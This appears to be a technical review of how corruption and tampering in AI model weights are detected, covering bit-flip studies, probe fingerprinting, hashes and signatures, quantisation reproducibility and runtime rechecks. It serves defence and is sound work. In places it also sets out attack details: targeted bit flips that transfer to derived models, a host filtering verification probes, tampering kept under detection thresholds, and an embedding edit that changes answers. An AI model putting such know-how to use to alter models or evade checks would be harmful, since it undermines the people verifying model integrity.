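Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, looked for patterns across a damaged model's answers. They took the top 64 bits chosen by each of five published methods in three language models and simulated flipping each bit separately. The test included 1,140 four-option questions from MMLU. For each flip, they recorded how often the model's most common first token appeared.

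The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that had each effect. It covers two of the methods, GenBFA's and the search by Rakin, He and Fan.

| Model | Method | Perplexity of 1,000 or more | 10% to 50% of accuracy lost | At least 50% of accuracy lost | Same token on over half the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GenBFA | 61 | 63 | 1 | 53 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rakin | 2 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
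| Mistral-7B | GenBFA | 48 | 1 | 62 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Rakin | 6 | 1 | 44 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GenBFA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rakin | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

GenBFA's flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 8.43 to at least 1,000 in 61 of 64 cases, though the harm seems only moderate when judged by accuracy. For 60 of the flips, at least 90% of the top tokens were not one of the letters A to D. As with OLMo-7B, the model could keep more than half of its accuracy only if the scoring ignored all tokens except those four letters.

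Guessing also limits how far these scores can fall, because it gets 25% of the questions right. Llama-2-7B originally scored 47.1%, so a fall to 25% would be a loss of 47% of its original score. For Mistral-7B, which started at 64.1%, it would be a loss of 61%. The two models would therefore appear in different columns even if both were reduced to guessing.

Rakin's method produced a less visible kind of damage in Llama-2-7B. After at least 14 of its flips, the model lost less than 10% of its accuracy but gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. For 61 of the 64 flips, every answer was one of the four letters, so a format check would have missed the problem. Counting how often the model gave each answer would have revealed the pattern, though an accuracy test would have shown little.

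Wang and colleagues don't report how often the undamaged model gives its most common answer. It probably does so no more than half the time, because none of the 64 other flips that barely affected the model pushed the share above half.

Counting how often a model gives each answer can also miss corruption. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 of the flips chosen by Rakin's method removed half or more of the model's accuracy without making any one answer dominant.

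Wang and colleagues then flipped the same bits, without searching for new ones, in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of these are built on an existing language model that is trained further, so their weights can differ from the original's. In the three models built on Llama-2-7B, all 64 of GenBFA's flips removed at least half of the accuracy. In those built on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 did.

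The flips may seem more harmful in the models built on Llama-2-7B than in Llama-2-7B itself partly because the picture questions have no fixed options, so guessing scores close to zero. Even so, the harmful positions clearly carried over to those models. This fits Yu's finding that super weights stay in the same place when a language model is trained further. An attacker could therefore study a public language model to find weak points in a product built on it.

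Gemma-2-2B and its vision-language models were much harder to damage. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models have less extreme activations, but did not test this. All the bits in the study came from methods designed to find harmful ones, so the results don't show how often a random bit flip would have these effects.

### How many tests are enough?

If a share p of inputs reveals the damage, the chance that n independent tests include at least one of them is

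1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of inputs that reveal the damage | 100 tests | 300 tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Someone who runs 300 tests and finds no difference can be fairly confident that the damage affects less than about 1% of inputs, but a million queries could still include thousands of wrong answers.

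The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. If the test set leaves out the questions that TFL targets, testing won't reveal the false answers to them, though it might reveal the attack's side effects.

The formula also depends on the tester recognising a wrong answer. If the tester knows only that the original model scored 80% on a different set of questions, a one-point loss would go unnoticed, because chance typically moves a score on 300 questions by about 2.3 percentage points. A tester who has recorded the original model's answers to the same 300 questions can see every changed answer.

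A few changed answers don't prove that a model is corrupted. Felicio found that when models computed logits in BF16, the two highest were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of steps. A different graphics processor or software version could presumably break those ties differently, even with identical weights.

### Why sensitive probes exaggerate the damage

A tester can learn more from each query by choosing inputs on which the model is nearly undecided, because a small change in the weights can alter its answers to them. Several research groups have developed ways to make such inputs, called probes or fingerprints. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods on image classifiers.

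They made 270 modified models, using bit flips, quantisation, deleted weights, further training and two kinds of deliberate tampering. On average, a modification changed the label of 7.1% of ordinary images, but of 13% to 49% of the probes. Someone who took the probe results as typical would overestimate the change on ordinary images by a factor of about two to seven. (This follows from their figures but is not the point of their paper.)

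Hoque and colleagues study a different problem, in which a company runs someone else's classifier and secretly alters it. The owner can check the classifier only by sending it images and looking at the labels it returns. If the company can recognise these test images, it can label them with a saved copy of the original model and use the altered one for everyone else.

The probes' sensitivity makes them easier to detect. The company can make its own altered copy of the model and flag any image whose label changes. If the label changes for 49.4% of probes and 7.1% of ordinary images, the company would correctly sort 71% of an equal mix (the average of 49.4% and 92.9%). Detectors that Hoque and colleagues trained for each method did far better, catching 96% to 100% of probes while wrongly flagging at most 5% of ordinary images.

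The next table shows how many images the owner would have to send, on average, to see ten changed labels. Without filtering, each figure is ten divided by the share of labels that change.

| Images sent | Labels changed | Needed without filtering | Needed if the company filters probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 141 | 143 |
| SSF probes | 13.0% | 77 | 96,400 |
| MiSentry probes | 20.8% | 48 | 1,651 |
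| PublicCheck probes | 29.4% | 34 | 2,602 |
| IBSF probes | 45.8% | 22 | 61,400 |
| SDBF probes | 49.4% | 20 | at least 450,000 |

Ordinary images are a better choice than probes against a dishonest company that knows the method. Probes can keep their advantage if the company has prepared for a different method. A detector trained on MiSentry probes missed most PublicCheck probes, and the owner needed only 44 PublicCheck probes on average.

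When corruption is accidental, no one is trying to filter out the probes, so they remain an efficient way to check whether a model has changed. Testers should use ordinary inputs to estimate how much users would notice.

On small devices, a tester can also detect changes without checking the model's answers. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) compared the electrical power a microcontroller used while running a neural network with a recording made when the model was known to be intact. Using five runs per check, the method detected every alteration in the tests, including injected faults, with no false alarms. It requires physical measurements of the device, so a customer can't use it on a model in a distant data centre.

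### Models that did not respond to their input

A test can also find no difference because it isn't working. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test of language models for a programming error that lets later tokens affect earlier positions. The test changes the last token of a text and checks that the results for all earlier tokens stay the same.

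Three models from the Falcon-H1 family, with about 0.5, 1.5 and 7.6 billion parameters, seemed to pass perfectly, but the test missed every fault that Kim and colleagues added to them. They added 24 faults of this kind to each model, one at a time, as a positive control, which checks that a test can detect a known fault. The test had found all 192 such faults in eight other models.

The loaded models produced exactly the same output for different inputs. Even the results for the last token stayed the same when that token changed. The logits otherwise looked plausible. They had normal sizes, varied from one position to the next and contained no NaN values, so a search for invalid numbers would have found nothing.

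Kim and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their software displayed a warning during loading that some optional components were missing or incompatible, but they did not test whether this was responsible. They do not claim that the published models are faulty. One clue is that the lists of numbers representing the two tokens differed by only about 4 × 10^−23, so the difference between the inputs had almost vanished before the first layer.

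A clean result on a corruption test is reliable only if the same loaded model also passes a positive control, because a damaged weight may have no effect on the output of a model that doesn't respond to its input. The tester can send two different prompts and check that the outputs differ, then deliberately damage a copy of the model, for example by setting a known super weight to zero, and confirm that the test detects the change.

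## What do hashes and signatures of a model file prove?

A matching hash shows that a model file is identical to an earlier one, and a valid signature shows who vouched for the earlier one. Together they can reveal any later change to the file, including changes that behavioural tests would miss. They don't show that the model works or cover anything that happens after the check.

### How a user checks a signed model

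Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or digest, under a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit digests. The CRC32 checksums in PyTorch's archives are weaker, because an attacker can easily alter a file without changing its CRC32.

A different SHA-256 digest shows that a model file has changed, but not whether the change matters. In the fruit classifier, the apple bias is 0.05. Flipping its last mantissa bit changes it by about 0.000000004, which would almost never alter an answer. Flipping its top exponent bit makes the network call every fruit an apple. Either flip gives a completely different digest, and the chance that a random change leaves the digest the same is about 1 in 10^77.

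The user also has to know that the digest they are comparing against is genuine, which is the purpose of a digital signature. The publisher has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Verification then works like this:

1. The publisher computes the digest of every file in the release and lists the digests in a file called a manifest.
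2. The publisher signs the manifest with the private key.
3. The user checks the signature with the public key, which has to come from a source the user already trusts.
4. The user computes the digest of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest.
5. The user loads the model only if every digest matches and no file is missing or extra.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, tried such a check on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion parameters. They altered six tensors that hold 0.019% of the parameters. The check accepted the original files, rejected the altered ones and identified the six tensors. (Identifying them takes a digest for each tensor, since the digest of a whole file shows only that something in it changed.)

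Checking only part of the model could have missed the change. The six tensors control how the model uses a large table of stored values, but the table was intact, so its digest would still have matched.

### Faults that pass the check

Fogel and colleagues say their check can't detect that a model was already harmful when the publisher signed it, or that an attacker took over the signing or build system and signed a harmful model. They say it also can't detect changes made to the weights after the check.

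*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool for saving Python models that stores each model's SHA-256 digest in a manifest beside the file. The tool can also protect the manifest with an HMAC, a code computed from the manifest and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, so it doesn't show which of the key's holders made the file. Dhekne tested eight kinds of tampering.

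| What the attacker does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the model but not the manifest | Rejected | The digest no longer matches |
| Changes the digest in an unprotected manifest | Rejected | The digest no longer matches |
| Replaces a protected model and manifest with an unprotected pair | Rejected | The user requires an HMAC |
| Replaces both and uses an unknown key | Rejected | The HMAC is invalid |
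| Replaces a model and its unprotected manifest | Accepted | The new digest matches the new model |
| Changes the model's description in an unprotected manifest | Accepted | The digest covers only the model |
| Replaces both and uses the shared key | Accepted | The HMAC is valid |
| Puts back an older protected pair | Accepted | The old HMAC is still valid |

Dhekne predicted all eight results. They confirm that the tool follows its design, but they don't measure how many real attacks it would stop.

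A hash shown next to a download on a website is an unprotected manifest. It helps a user detect a damaged download, but someone who controls the website can replace the file and the hash together. A signature prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the private key. But it doesn't prevent the last attack in the table, because the signature on an old release stays valid after the publisher finds a fault in the release. To detect that attack, the user must know which version is current.

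### Exact copies of models that don't work

A file can be exactly what its publisher intended and still be useless. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 models that can write code, all quantised or 16-bit, from the official library of Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Seven produced text at normal speed but failed almost completely. Six of these solved none of the 164 programming tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were heavily compressed versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters.

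Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched Ollama's file exactly, so the files were not corrupted. The fault was in the quantisation settings, which did not use an importance matrix. The quantisation program uses this matrix, measured by running the model on sample text, to tell which rounding errors matter most. Adding a matrix to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B raised its score from 0 tasks to between 76 and 113 at three of the four compression levels that had failed. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B worked without one, so the settings alone don't predict a failure.

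If Ollama had signed these files, the signatures would have been valid. A mismatch can also be misleading. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya compared the same files with ones made using different settings and wrongly concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective.

A short behavioural test would have caught the failures. Patodiya's first screen used 15 programming tasks and took about 30 seconds of text generation per model. Of the models that passed, 66 were tested further, and all 66 worked. A publisher could run a test like this before signing.

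### Why honest quantisation can give different bytes

The company that trains a model may sign its full-precision weights, but many users run a quantised version made by someone else, which the company's signature doesn't cover. The person who made that version can sign it, but this only proves who signed it, and a dishonest person can sign an altered file.

A user could instead repeat the quantisation and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows that the hashes often differ even when everyone is honest, because programs round differently. Some programs calculate a × b + c and round once at the end, while others also round the product before adding c. With three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the program first rounds the product to 5.61, but 0.0088 if it rounds only the final result.

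Rounding differences matter because the quantisation program tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales give almost the same error, a rounding difference can make the program store a different scale, and often different integers as well.

Liu and Tsai quantised the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer and a Linux machine. Repeating the process on one machine always gave the same bytes, but the two machines produced different files in three of the four formats tested. A compiler setting that turns off the one-step calculation made the files match in all four formats. The setting had no clear effect on quality (perplexity was 10.750 compared with 10.744). A proposal to adopt it in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

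Liu and Tsai also examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Under their rules, none recorded everything a user would need to repeat the quantisation, partly because GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler. In a trial on eight files from four of the repositories, they could still reproduce seven exactly on the Linux machine once they had worked out the missing settings.

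The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. When it was recalculated from the same weights and text, none of its 186 entries matched the published matrix exactly. Using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers would therefore have to release the matrix and its hash for others to verify the quantised file.

### How much tampering the variation could hide

If a user can't reproduce the exact file, they have to judge whether the differences came from tampering. Liu and Tsai measured how far each weight moved, in standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. In a 4-bit version of the model, a different compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Raising or lowering one stored integer by one step typically moved a weight by 0.27 standard deviations. To separate the two kinds of change, they counted the weights that had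 moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

When the user knew which two build environments to compare, this count reliably revealed tampering that changed at least 0.02% of the weights in a 4-bit tensor. For the other formats, the threshold was between 0.005% and 0.05%. A user who doesn't know how the file was built has to allow for more variation between untampered builds, which raised the threshold to about 0.2% of the whole model's weights. An attacker who stayed just under that threshold could change about 2 million of the 1.1 billion 4-bit weights by one step each without standing out.

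These thresholds apply to one-step changes at random positions. As with bit flips, the number of changes poorly predicts the harm, so Liu and Tsai also looked at the largest single change in the file. Honest rebuilds never moved a weight by more than 2.36 standard deviations, while changing one weight as far as its 4-bit integer allows moved it by at least 2.40. They measured this narrow gap in only one family of models.

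A targeted edit passed both tests. In this model, the same list of weights represents a token in the input and computes its logit in the output. Liu and Tsai changed the weights in one token's list, each by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which could raise the token's logit by about 4. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method changed the answers to two of the three prompts they tried.

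An exact hash comparison would have caught this edit, which is why Liu and Tsai recommend making quantisation reproducible instead of relying on statistics. They propose that whoever quantises a model sign a manifest of the inputs, settings and software used. Others could then repeat the quantisation and publish whether their result matched. This wouldn't help if someone had prepared the full-precision weights to make the model misbehave after quantisation, because anyone who repeated the quantisation would reproduce the fault.

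### Changes that leave the weights alone

A hash of the weights covers only part of what determines a model's answers. If someone swaps "apple" and "lemon" in the fruit classifier's list of class names, the network will label apples as lemons with its weights unchanged. The computation graph, which lists the program's operations and the connections between them, can also change while the weights stay the same. For example, someone could remove the ReLU step from the fruit classifier without touching any of its 15 parameters. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) points out that checksums of the weights miss such edits and recommends hashing or signing the full graph.

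For a language model, the manifest should also cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Patodiya found that the 12 versions of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B in Ollama's library, including the 16-bit one, each solved at most 6 of the 15 screening tasks. Their files lacked a tokenizer setting, which changed 6% to 8% of the prompt tokens. The missing setting may not be the cause of the low scores, since 14 other files without it worked. A hash of the whole GGUF file would cover such settings, unlike a comparison of the tensors alone.

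Software can change as well. Dhekne's tool records the versions of Python and several common machine-learning packages when it saves a model. By default, it warns the user if the relevant versions have changed when the model is loaded. It gave the expected result in all 14 tests, including one in which it ignored changes to six unrelated packages. It doesn't fully cover graphics drivers or hardware. A version change also doesn't necessarily affect the model's answers.

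A checksum is also useless if no program compares it with the file. The ONNX format can store a model's weights in a separate file from its computation graph and record a checksum for the weight file. *ONNX external_data checksum gap*, an upload to Hugging Face, reports that ONNX's own checker and a program for running ONNX models both accepted a weight file that didn't match its checksum. The uploader had replaced the value 1 with 999, and the model's output became 999 without a warning.

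This is one person's undated test of particular software versions, so it needs confirmation. Comparing the checksum would catch accidental damage to the weight file, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who could also edit the main ONNX file and replace the checksum. A signed manifest covering both files would protect against that.

### What publishers, hubs and loaders do now

Some publishers already sign their models. According to Liu and Tsai, the Open Source Security Foundation has published a standard for model signing, and Nvidia uses it for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools, also supports models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that Sigstore links each signature to the signer's online identity and records it in a log. The log could help a publisher notice that someone else has signed a model in its name. These sources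 don't show how many publishers sign their models or how many users check the signatures.

Ollama's library gives each model a manifest with its own digest, so people can tell whether they have the same version. When a reader reproduced one of Patodiya's failures on a different computer, they recorded this digest with the result. But Patodiya found no record of functional testing in any of the model libraries examined.

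Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, unsafe pickle files and leaked passwords or keys. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that no other hub it examined had active, documented security measures of this kind. A model that passes gets a "Safe" label, but the label is not evidence that its weights are correct. A flipped exponent bit adds no malicious code, so a file with one could pass every scan.

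The safetensors, PyTorch and llama.cpp loaders mainly check a file's structure. They don't ordinarily check the file against a publisher's signed digest, so the user or the company that runs the model has to add that step.

### Rechecking weights after loading

Dhekne's tool took 3.3 seconds to check each gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes), so a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight would take about 43 seconds. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor.

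One system moved the hash calculation to the GPU, which made model checks up to 269 times faster. Hashing usually works through a file one block at a time. The system can instead use a Merkle tree, which hashes the blocks separately, then hashes the digests in pairs until only one is left. This lets the GPU process many blocks at once, and a change to any weight still changes the final digest. The system can also keep a digest for each layer, which helps locate the damage.

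Gan and Ghodsi check the weights as they enter GPU memory, and their design covers only tampering before that point. Recomputing the digest while the model runs could also detect later changes, such as a Rowhammer bit flip or an error that ECC had wrongly "corrected". The reference digest would have to be computed from the weights in memory just after a verified load, because programs often convert or rearrange weights as they load them. It would also have to be stored where an attacker couldn't change it.

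How much rechecking slows the model depends mostly on how often the program does it. A GPU that can read 700 gigabytes per second needs at least 0.02 seconds to read the 14 gigabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model. Generating one token for one user also requires reading nearly all the weights once, so checking before every token would roughly double the time at best. Checking once a minute would add very little time, even if hashing took several times longer than reading. But a bit that flips just after a check could affect every answer for the next minute.

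Checking a random sample of blocks is cheaper but works badly for the most dangerous changes. Liu and Tsai give the chance of finding at least one altered block as

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Here N is the number of blocks, m is the number altered, k is the number checked, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 of them have changed, checking 3% of the blocks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one has changed, the same chance requires checking 95% of the blocks, and one bad weight can be enough to ruin a model. A program could instead check a different 1% each round, which would cover every block in 100 rounds but could leave a damaged weight in use until the last round.
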